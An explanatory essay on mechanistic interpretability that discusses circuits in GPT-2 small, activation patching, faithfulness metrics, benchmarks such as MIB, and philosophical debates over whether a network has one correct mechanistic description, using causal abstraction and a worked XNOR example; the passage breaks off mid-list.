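# Ground truth in neural networks and what mechanistic interpretability benchmarks can claim

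## What a mechanistic description is and how a benchmark scores it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers have to break the network into parts and work out what they do, because nobody designs those parts. Developers design a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

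A mechanistic description is an account of which internal parts of a network do what, and how together they produce a given behaviour. Several research groups have built benchmarks (standard tests with a common score) to compare the methods that find such descriptions. Scoring a description is harder than scoring a network. To score an image classifier, a researcher has people label photographs "cat" or "dog" and counts how often the classifier's answers match the labels. There is no such label for an explanation of how the classifier works. *ExplainBench* (2025), a proposal for testing explanations of individual decisions, notes that ordinary machine learning has accuracy and related measures, while interpretability has no agreed measure. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that equally valid explanations may differ in framing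 or level of abstraction, so a mismatch between two explanations need not be an error.

### Networks, circuits and features

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model continues with "Mary", the indirect object, as an English speaker would. Much of the field's working vocabulary developed around sentences like this.

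A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the Mary-and-John sentence the interesting quantity is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.)

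The model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads and one block of artificial neurons, called an MLP. An attention head scores each earlier word and brings over information from those with high scores. An MLP transforms the information at one word position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total for each position, called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. A part's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input. They change with every sentence, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same.

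A network's computation graph has a node for each head and each MLP, and an arrow wherever the output of one feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and arrows that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They claim that it finds all the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. "Duplicate token heads" act at the second "John", attend to the first, and pass on its position. "S-inhibition heads" act at the last word and turn the next group's attention away from "John". The "name mover heads" then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Smaller groups support these, while two heads have the opposite effect and lower the logit of "Mary".

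The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running, and when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads are a circuit for the task given what the MLPs contribute.

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong parts to name. A single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other, which makes any one-line account of it misleading. Many researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to a single concept. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that researchers train to rewrite the network's activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

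x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where x is the activation, each v is a dictionary item, each f is the strength of that item on the current input (mostly zero), b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many items as the activation had numbers, and ε still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. On subject-verb agreement in a small model, fewer than 100 dots explained most of the performance when the dots were features and error terms; with neurons it took around 1,500 to explain half. The comparison flatters features, since each error term is a large undivided lump, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. But the size of a circuit clearly depends on what the researcher has decided to count as a part.

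### Ablation and interchange intervention

Looking at activations shows only what goes along with what. To find out what a part contributes, researchers change it and watch the output.

Ablation is a blunter method that replaces a component's signal with one that carries no information about the sentence at hand. Wang and colleagues used averages as replacements because zeros gave noisy results. Later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual level of output, which zeros don't preserve. To ablate the name movers on the Mary-and-John sentence, they would run the model on sentences with the same template and three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave an apple to") and average each name mover's output at the last word. Then they would run the original sentence, overwrite the name movers' outputs with those averages, let the later layers compute as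 usual, and measure the logit difference.

Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although the description implies that it should collapse. Other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, took over their function. An ablation therefore shows how the network behaves without a component, which can differ greatly from what the component does when it is present.

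An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which goes like this for the running example:

1. Choose a second sentence that differs in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John".
2. Run the network on the second sentence and save the activations of the component under study, say the S-inhibition heads at the last word.
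3. Run the network on the original sentence, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the later layers finish and see how far the output has moved from "Mary" towards "John".

A large shift means that the component carries information about the difference between the two sentences. The shift doesn't measure information about what they share, such as being English or being about a store, so the choice of the second sentence determines what the experiment can find. Changing the giver from John to Mary changes both which name is repeated and where that name first appears. Wang and colleagues tested these two changes separately for the heads that detect repetition. Patching in activations from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in a different position cut the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences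 that repeated a different name in the same position cut it by under 8% as much. These heads therefore pass on a position and hardly any information about the name itself, which no ablation would have shown.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the answer. Spoiling A in a good run changes nothing, because B still works, but restoring A in a spoiled run brings the answer back. If the network needs both A and B, spoiling A removes the answer, and restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that spoiling tests whether a component is necessary, restoring tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other.

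### The faithfulness ratio

Both techniques extend from single components to whole circuits. Ablate everything outside a circuit, run what is left, and compare it with the full network. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if this leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. In practice the behaviour always changes somewhat, so researchers need a degree. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark whose name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, adopt a ratio from Marks and colleagues:

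f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a performance measure, such as the average logit difference. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the network with every component ablated. The ratio is the circuit's performance gain over the empty circuit as a share of the full network's gain.

Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5, and a candidate circuit 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. If removing the heads that push against the right answer raises the circuit's score to 3.8, then f = (3.8 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 1.1, and the circuit outperforms the full network. That is a good result for someone looking for the parts that help with the task, but for someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer, the best value is exactly 1, because the heads that push the wrong way are part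 of the mechanism.

The zero point matters as well. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they divide the circuit's score by the network's without subtracting the empty circuit. By that reckoning the invented circuit gets 2.9 / 3.5, or 83%, where the ratio gave 80%. And if a different ablation had left the empty circuit at 1.5 and the candidate still at 2.9, f would be 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. (Ablation also changes the signals that reach the circuit itself, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, argue that the score can misrank circuits for this reason.)

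Faithfulness scores only the choice of components, while a mechanistic description also includes what those components do. If one researcher says that the 26 heads rule out repeated names and another says that they do something else, f is the same for both.

### Two routes to an explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Researchers can start with either one.

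Wang and colleagues first located the heads involved, working backwards from the logits and looking at each step for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found. They then investigated what each group of heads did. The name movers, for instance, gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59, and tests of their weights showed that they copy a name they attend to over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. This method needs no hypothesis at the start, but its weak point is the final interpretation, when a person looks at a head's behaviour and decides what to call it.

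The other route starts from a proposed algorithm. A researcher might suspect that the network keeps track of the position of the repeated name. They write a small program with a variable for that position, then search the activations for a place that behaves like the variable. To test a candidate, they perform an interchange intervention on both sides, changing the variable in the program, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the outputs agree. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree, and causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the effects match. Because the researcher chooses the label before the experiment, the results can contradict it. But researchers can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which ones to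 try.

### What a benchmark fixes and what it ranks

Research groups that study the same behaviour with different sentences, ablations and metrics can't compare their scores, because each of those choices affects the result. A benchmark holds the choices constant. Mueller and colleagues use four openly available models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. They generate 40,000 indirect-object sentences and keep a private test set with names that don't appear in the public sentences. Some pairings of model and task don't make sense because the model can hardly do the task, which leaves little to explain. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 92% of the indirect objects right but 6% of the multiple-choice questions.

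They also fix the partner sentence for every interchange intervention. The choice of partner matters because replacing one name with a random name changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one. The metric is the logit difference, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

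MIB ranks methods in two tracks. In one, a method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The benchmark computes f for each circuit and measures both the area under the resulting curve, which rewards performance, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the network's own behaviour. The other track uses matched interventions to rank methods for locating a given variable of a proposed algorithm. Neither ranking requires knowing the correct explanation. Without that knowledge, nobody knows how high a score could go, and Mueller and colleagues say that the best and worst possible areas are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. If they knew the circuit, they could count the right and wrong connections, so they trained one extra model to contain a known circuit.

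Others look for a substitute answer key. Haklay and colleagues compared an AI agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts, and found faults in the experts' explanations. The experts had labelled one head in a small model a "previous token head", but on 150 ordinary text samples, it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. *DECODE* (2026) treats agreement among several automated explainers as a sign of reliability, but acknowledges that they may share a bias. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) argues that the controlled settings of existing benchmarks reveal little about frontier models.

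### Three questions about the missing answer key

People who say that a network has, or lacks, a "ground truth" explanation may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether the network has a determinate causal structure at all. At the level of the computation graph, it does. The weights are fixed and the operations are arithmetic, so overwriting a given head's output with a given value has a definite effect on the logit of "Mary". Anyone with the model can measure that effect, because they have a kind of access to the network that no neuroscientist has to a brain.

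Even so, more than one *higher-level* description of this structure may be correct. Wang and colleagues state the rule for the task in two ways: output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, or strike out repeated names and output the rest. Both give the right name in every sentence of the task, including "Mary" in the running example. A realist holds that at most one of them describes the network's actual mechanism. A pragmatist asks which of them helps to predict and control the network, and may accept both. Sharkey and colleagues lean towards pragmatism when they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of mechanisms to predict a network's behaviour or achieve other practical goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

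If one of the descriptions is correct, present evidence may not show which, but it can sometimes rule some out. The two rules make different predictions when both names occur twice, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did not increase errors. This suggests that repetition matters, which counts against the rule about subjects. But the model still ranked the right name higher about three times in four, even though striking out repeated names would have left no name to output, so the other rule isn't correct as worded either. In networks small enough to check every candidate, Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations that passed the standard tests perfectly. Such a tie might mean that no fact distinguishes the candidates, or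 only that the tests are too weak to detect it.

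## Four meanings of ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the labels researchers score a model against. In interpretability, it may refer to any of four things: the complete record of a network's weights and activations, a mechanism that designers put into a network, a published circuit that researchers accept, or the one correct higher-level description of a network whose mechanism nobody designed. Only the last is in serious dispute. We can know some of these better than others, and a method that agrees with one may be wrong about the rest.

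### Records, planted mechanisms and reference circuits

Anyone who has a model's weights can obtain the complete record. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can log every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. The record can be wrong only through mundane errors, such as a logging bug or a mix-up between two versions of the model.

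A description can agree with the record and still explain little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a "straightforward explanation" that every network has, a list of every step of its computation on a given input. The list is a formal proof that this input leads to this output, but it is as long as the computation itself and doesn't identify any of the concepts the network has learned. Disagreement with the record matters more. If a description implies that ablating some head will lower the logit of "Mary", and the logit doesn't change, the description is wrong on that point.

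In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine neuroscientists with equally complete access to a brain. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that such neuroscientists would still be far from explaining thought.

A planted mechanism is one that designers know because they put it there. Geiger and colleagues give a small example with weights chosen by hand. The network takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄. It outputs yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Two neurons in the first layer handle the first comparison. One outputs x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, except that each outputs zero when its result would be negative. Their outputs are equal, both zero, when x₁ and x₂ match, and exactly one is positive when they differ.

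Designers can be wrong about a planted mechanism. They may have made a mistake in the weights, or the network may have learned a second route to the same answer if they trained the mechanism in. Recovering the mechanism shows that a method works on that network, which may not resemble naturally trained ones.

The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small have become a reference circuit. Here the ground truth is what competent researchers concluded from their experiments, and such conclusions can be wrong, as with Haklay and colleagues' mislabelled head in another published circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries, cites evidence that circuits vary with minor experimental choices and often fail to generalise. A method that agrees with a reference circuit has reproduced an earlier finding, possibly with its errors,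 and a method that corrected one of those errors would score lower as a result.

Nobody has the correct higher-level description of a naturally trained network. If one exists, researchers can learn about it only through evidence, and any description they propose could be wrong. A method that agreed with the correct description would be right about how the network works, which is what people would like a benchmark score to show.

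### Mechanisms, levels and purposes

Philosophers of biology discussed what makes a mechanism the right one well before anyone asked the question about language models. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. At a synapse, for instance, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the next neuron. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Machamer and colleagues require both, because an entity causes something only by doing something. By this definition, a list of 26 attention heads is at most half of a mechanistic description, because it gives the entities without their activities.

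They also hold that a complete description has no gaps. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B → C and can't say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation is incomplete at that arrow. Wang and colleagues' account has such gaps because it leaves out what most of the MLPs contribute.

Stuart Glennan, another of these "new mechanists", defined a mechanism in 1996 as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts that interact according to direct causal laws (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). Machamer and colleagues object to including laws, which they rarely find in biology, but they too treat a mechanism as something that explains a phenomenon. Some philosophers use the name "Glennan's Law" for the idea that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and that relevance to the phenomenon determines which parts belong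 to the mechanism.

In GPT-2 small, then, there is no such thing as "the mechanism" until someone names a behaviour. The parts that make the model assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" may differ from the parts that make it predict a name at all. But once the behaviour is fixed, whether a given head contributes to it is a matter of fact. Machamer and colleagues regard entities and activities as real. They bring in human interests mainly when they discuss functions, because calling an activity a function means seeing it in a context that someone considers important.

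Mechanisms also nest inside one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron firing, which can be one simple step in a larger mechanism but also has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real than the other.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished levels of a different sort in 1982. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate them, they are:

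1. The computational level, which covers the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate. In the Mary-and-John task, the goal is to name the person who receives the apple.
2. The algorithmic level, which covers the representations and steps. Wang and colleagues' account of how the heads rule out the repeated name belongs here.
3. The implementation level, which covers the physical realisation. In a language model this means multiplying matrices of weights on particular chips.

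All three descriptions can be true of the same run of the same model. Marr's levels are three ways of describing one system, whereas the new mechanists' levels relate a whole to its parts. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024) warn in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science* that people easily confuse levels of mechanisms with other notions of level, such as size scales. When two interpretability researchers say they work "at different levels", it helps to ask which kind they mean.

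Bas van Fraassen and Angela Potochnik tie explanation more closely to purposes. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question, which is incomplete without a contrast. "Why did the model output 'Mary'?" could mean "rather than 'John'" or "rather than 'the'", and researchers choose such a contrast whenever they pick the second sentence for an interchange intervention. Potochnik argues that scientists simplify on purpose and that their interests determine which causal patterns an explanation should bring out. *The Dead Salmons* cites both to support its view that explanations are useful models for predicting, manipulating and controlling a system.

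### The argument for a correct description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains explanations of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract them. They call the ideal one the "ur-explanation", which accounts for the network's behaviour on some set of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer. This is stricter than the behavioural faithfulness measured by the ratio f, which compares only outputs.

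They also define which explanations count as mechanistic. There are four conditions:

- The explanation is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it. An account based on a chatbot's written reasoning fails this condition.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
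- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

Their follow-up, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), keeps all four. The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because features aren't visible in the way that heads and neurons are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support it with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Relativity makes predictions good enough to run satellite navigation, and this would be a miracle if the theory were nowhere near the truth. They apply the same reasoning twice, first to the network and then to the researcher's explanation of it:

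1. A well-trained network makes accurate predictions about inputs that it has never seen.
2. This success would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to the structure of the data.
3. So the network very probably contains such structure, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
4. Suppose that a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and that interventions confirm that these activations represent what the explanation claims.
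5. This success would be another miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.
6. So the explanation is probably close to correct.

For step 4, they use three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and patching the activation can make the network process an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

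Steps 1 to 3 are plausible for networks that generalise, though they don't guarantee that the structure is interesting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. Step 5 is weaker, because a good match is surprising only if wrong explanations seldom match. *The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" with a standard analysis. It lists similar results in interpretability, where several kinds of method, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction, have produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which had no success to explain. A realist can answer that the tests were too lenient and that a match at every layer is harder to get by luck. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves suspect that current statistical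 tests are much too weak to support the conclusion in step 6.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that there is something to find and that a good explanation comes close to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi further assert, in a single sentence, that there is exactly *one* ur-explanation. Their own definition makes this hard to defend. A step-by-step list of the whole computation matches every activation perfectly, so it would be the ur-explanation if matching were all that counted, yet nobody regards such a list as an explanation. They exclude it because it isn't concise or illuminating, but they also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. A person who wants to make crude interventions needs less detail than one who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe. They are therefore much less realist about which description is best than about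 what researchers are trying to describe.

### The argument against one

Williams and colleagues object to phrases like "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints" in two well-known surveys of the field. Such phrases imply that a network divides naturally into parts in only one way. Williams and colleagues point to feature splitting, in which training SAEs with different settings yields more or fewer features from the same network, some finer-grained than others. Researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Feature splitting, which many see as a flaw in the method, is a flaw only if there is one right set of features.

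Their alternative is explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. A pluralist can be a realist about all of these models. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should judge a division into parts pragmatically, by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches a unique "real" structure.

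*The Dead Salmons* makes this standard more precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network. A researcher has to specify the causal questions and their weights, the permitted form of the surrogate (such as a circuit or a causal graph), and a measure of its error. Circuit faithfulness is a special case in which the questions concern the network's behaviour on the task, the permitted surrogates are subsets of the computation graph, and the error measure might be the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the full network.

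The pragmatist's argument then runs as follows:

1. Any useful description leaves something out, since a description that left out nothing would be the record.
2. The weights alone don't settle what to leave out. That depends on which questions the description has to answer.
3. People who want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception ask different questions, and the best description for one group may be a poor one for another.
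4. So no description is correct independently of a purpose.

A realist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. A researcher's purposes determine which questions they ask, but once they have fixed the questions, the form and the measure, the network determines which circuits have the smallest error. *The Dead Salmons* itself relies on such facts. One of its main recommendations is to run each method on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and a positive result there can count as a false discovery only if there is a fact about whether the mechanism is present.

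The pragmatist can reply that these are facts about how a network responds to interventions, which everyone accepts. The pragmatist denies that there is a further fact about which simplification of those responses is *the* mechanism. But only some simplifications predict the results of interventions that nobody had tried when the simplifications were proposed. A pragmatist who explains this by saying that the good ones capture a real pattern has conceded most of what a realist wants. The pragmatist and the realist still disagree about whether two such patterns could conflict.

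### Which disagreements would trouble a realist

A realist can accept several good descriptions of the same network, just as a biologist accepts both neurons and ion channels. In the hand-built network, one neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Together, the two neurons also indicate whether the first two inputs match. This second description follows from the first if one ignores which neuron is active. Geiger and colleagues use the term "constructive abstraction" for a simplified model of this kind, which drops distinctions but still gets the effects of the matching interventions right.

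Suppose someone proposes a rival explanation at the same level, that the network compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth. This rule gives the same output as the original rule on every input, because both determine whether the number of ones is even. Testing outputs therefore can't distinguish the two rules, but examining activations can. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 both leave all four first-layer neurons at zero, although the first and third inputs differ in one case and match in the other. The later layers receive only the first layer's output, so no part of the network can represent the result of that comparison, and the rival explanation is false of this network regardless of its intended use.

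Some other apparent conflicts reflect different goals. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about a method that searches a network's activations for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Critics warned that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanations can still be used to predict and control the output. Both sides can be right, because an intervention can control the output without using the mechanism the network normally uses.

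Two descriptions may also differ only in their choice of variables. Geiger and colleagues describe the algorithm of the hand-built network with one variable for each pair of inputs, then rewrite it with one variable for the first pair and another for the final answer. Either set of variables can be calculated from the other, so the two versions contain the same information, but they differ in what counts as a single intervention. When a behaviour is overdetermined, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for it, two researchers may each have found a real pathway. They contradict each other only if one of them claims that no other pathway exists.

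A realist would have a problem if two descriptions of the same behaviour, at the same level and for the same goal, contradicted each other, couldn't be translated into each other, and both passed every intervention anyone could devise. The realist would then have to say either that one description is correct in a way no experiment could reveal, or that the network has no single correct description at that level. The tied descriptions that Méloux and colleagues found don't establish that this happens, because a further test might still decide between them.

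## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Researchers need a rule for when a network implements an algorithm before they can ask whether two descriptions of the network are both correct. One possible rule is that the network's states should match the algorithm's states step by step, but philosophers found a serious problem with this rule long before anyone applied it to language models.

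### Rocks, programs and causes

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that a loose notion of implementation lets almost any object run almost any program. For example, a traffic light program goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ and so on. If r₁ counts as red, r₂ as green, r₃ as amber and r₄ as red again, every step of the program corresponds to a step in the rock's history, so by this standard the rock runs the program. With different labels, it runs any other program too.

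David Chalmers replied that causal structure has to match too, including what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose the light turns amber early when a pedestrian presses a button. For the rock to run this program, some part of it would have to count as the button, and pressing that part would have to cause the "amber" state early. The labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers also split a program's state into several components and required that each correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the causal relations among the parts mirror those in the program. As Geiger and colleagues explain, Putnam and Searle had assumed programs whose whole state is a single label, and had put hardly any conditions on the labelling. Many philosophers presumed that stricter conditions like Chalmers's would solve the problem.

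### The condition for causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this requirement into an equation. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. In a network the variables are the neurons' outputs. In an algorithm they are the inputs, the intermediate results and the answer. The condition is

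τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

and its terms have these meanings:

- L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm).
- i is an intervention on the network, such as fixing two neurons at chosen values, and L_i is the network after that change.
- Run computes the values of all the variables, from the inputs forward.
- τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
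- ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching change.

A researcher can run the altered network and translate the result, or translate the alteration and run the algorithm with it. The condition holds if both routes give the same state for every intervention that ω covers. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so ordinary behaviour has to match as well. The rock's labels translate states, as τ does, but there is no ω to translate interventions.

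*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction adds this information. The researcher divides the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable and one for the remaining neurons, and computes each variable's value from its group alone.

### The XNOR network worked through

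Geiger, Harding and Icard's hand-built network is small enough to check completely. It outputs "yes" when both pairs of input bits match or neither does. The algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is the same for x₃ and x₄. The output C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂. The algorithm therefore consists of three XNOR gates, which test whether two bits are equal.

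The network's first layer has two neurons for each pair. Write a for the sum of the first two neurons' outputs, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b for the corresponding sum for the second pair. The second layer's four neurons output max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output neuron weights these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with 0:

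Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 counts as yes, and anything above 0 counts as no.

| Input pairs | a | b | Total before the cut-off | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Only the second matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| Only the first matches | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| Neither matches | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The last two weights have to be negative. At +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give a total of 1.98 and the wrong answer.

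B₁ corresponds to the first two neurons, and its value is 1 when their outputs are equal. We can test this on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, for which the network outputs no because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs, and the first two neurons output 1 and 0. Copying those two values into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1 makes both a and b equal to 1, which changes the network's output to yes. The matching intervention in the algorithm sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0, so the algorithm also outputs yes. The network and the algorithm agree for all 256 ordered pairs of inputs, whether the intervention is on B₁ or B₂.

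The translation still has to leave some states out. Forcing the first two neurons to output 1 would make them equal, so B₁ would count as 1, and with a matching second pair the algorithm would answer yes. But a would be 2 and Y would be 0.02, so the network would answer no. No input makes both neurons positive, and the definition allows τ to be undefined for states like this.

### The same system in other variables

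Geiger and colleagues' second algorithm for this task has a variable D₁ for the first pair, just like B₁, and a variable D₂ for the final answer. D₂ computes the answer in one step from all four inputs, and C copies it. The algorithm has no variable for the second pair, but B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal.

A simple intervention on B₁ changes the first algorithm's answer, but one on D₁ has no effect on the second's, because nothing else depends on D₁. Imitating "set B₁ to 1" in the second algorithm requires fixing D₁ at 1 and replacing the function for D₂ with one that checks only whether x₃ = x₄. Geiger and colleagues use "translation" for a change of variables that turns simple interventions into compound ones like this. If researchers may use any translation, the second algorithm implements the first. Many people would deny this, since the second algorithm never uses its comparison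 of the first pair. Simple interventions on the hand-built network favour the first algorithm, since copying the first two neurons' values changes the answer.

Banning translations altogether isn't practical, because training tends to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. In earlier experiments, Geiger and collaborators trained a network on a richer version of the equality task and couldn't find groups of neurons that behaved like B₁ and B₂. They found both variables after rotating a hidden layer's activation space, which is a mild translation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted translation. They leave open which translations to permit, and the strength of the definition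 depends almost entirely on that choice.

### Alignment maps and interchange-intervention accuracy

In experiments, an alignment map does the job of the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write it as φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher reserves some of the coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. An intervention on one variable then goes as follows:

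1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and apply φ to the layer's activations in both runs.
2. In the base run, replace the coordinates reserved for the variable with those from the source run.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to get ordinary activations back, and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the matching change in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Over N such trials, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is

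IIA = (1/N) Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

where the bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Researchers usually find φ by distributed alignment search, which trains φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. IIA then measures how often the outputs match on trials that the search didn't use. It compares only final outputs, whereas the equation for causal abstraction requires every variable to match. A flexible φ can therefore produce the right outputs by itself.

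### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter and colleagues proved how much room there is. If φ may be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on actual inputs, which is the kind researchers use in practice. The assumptions are:

1. *Countable inputs.* The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
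2. *Input-injectivity.* Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with random weights has this property with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.
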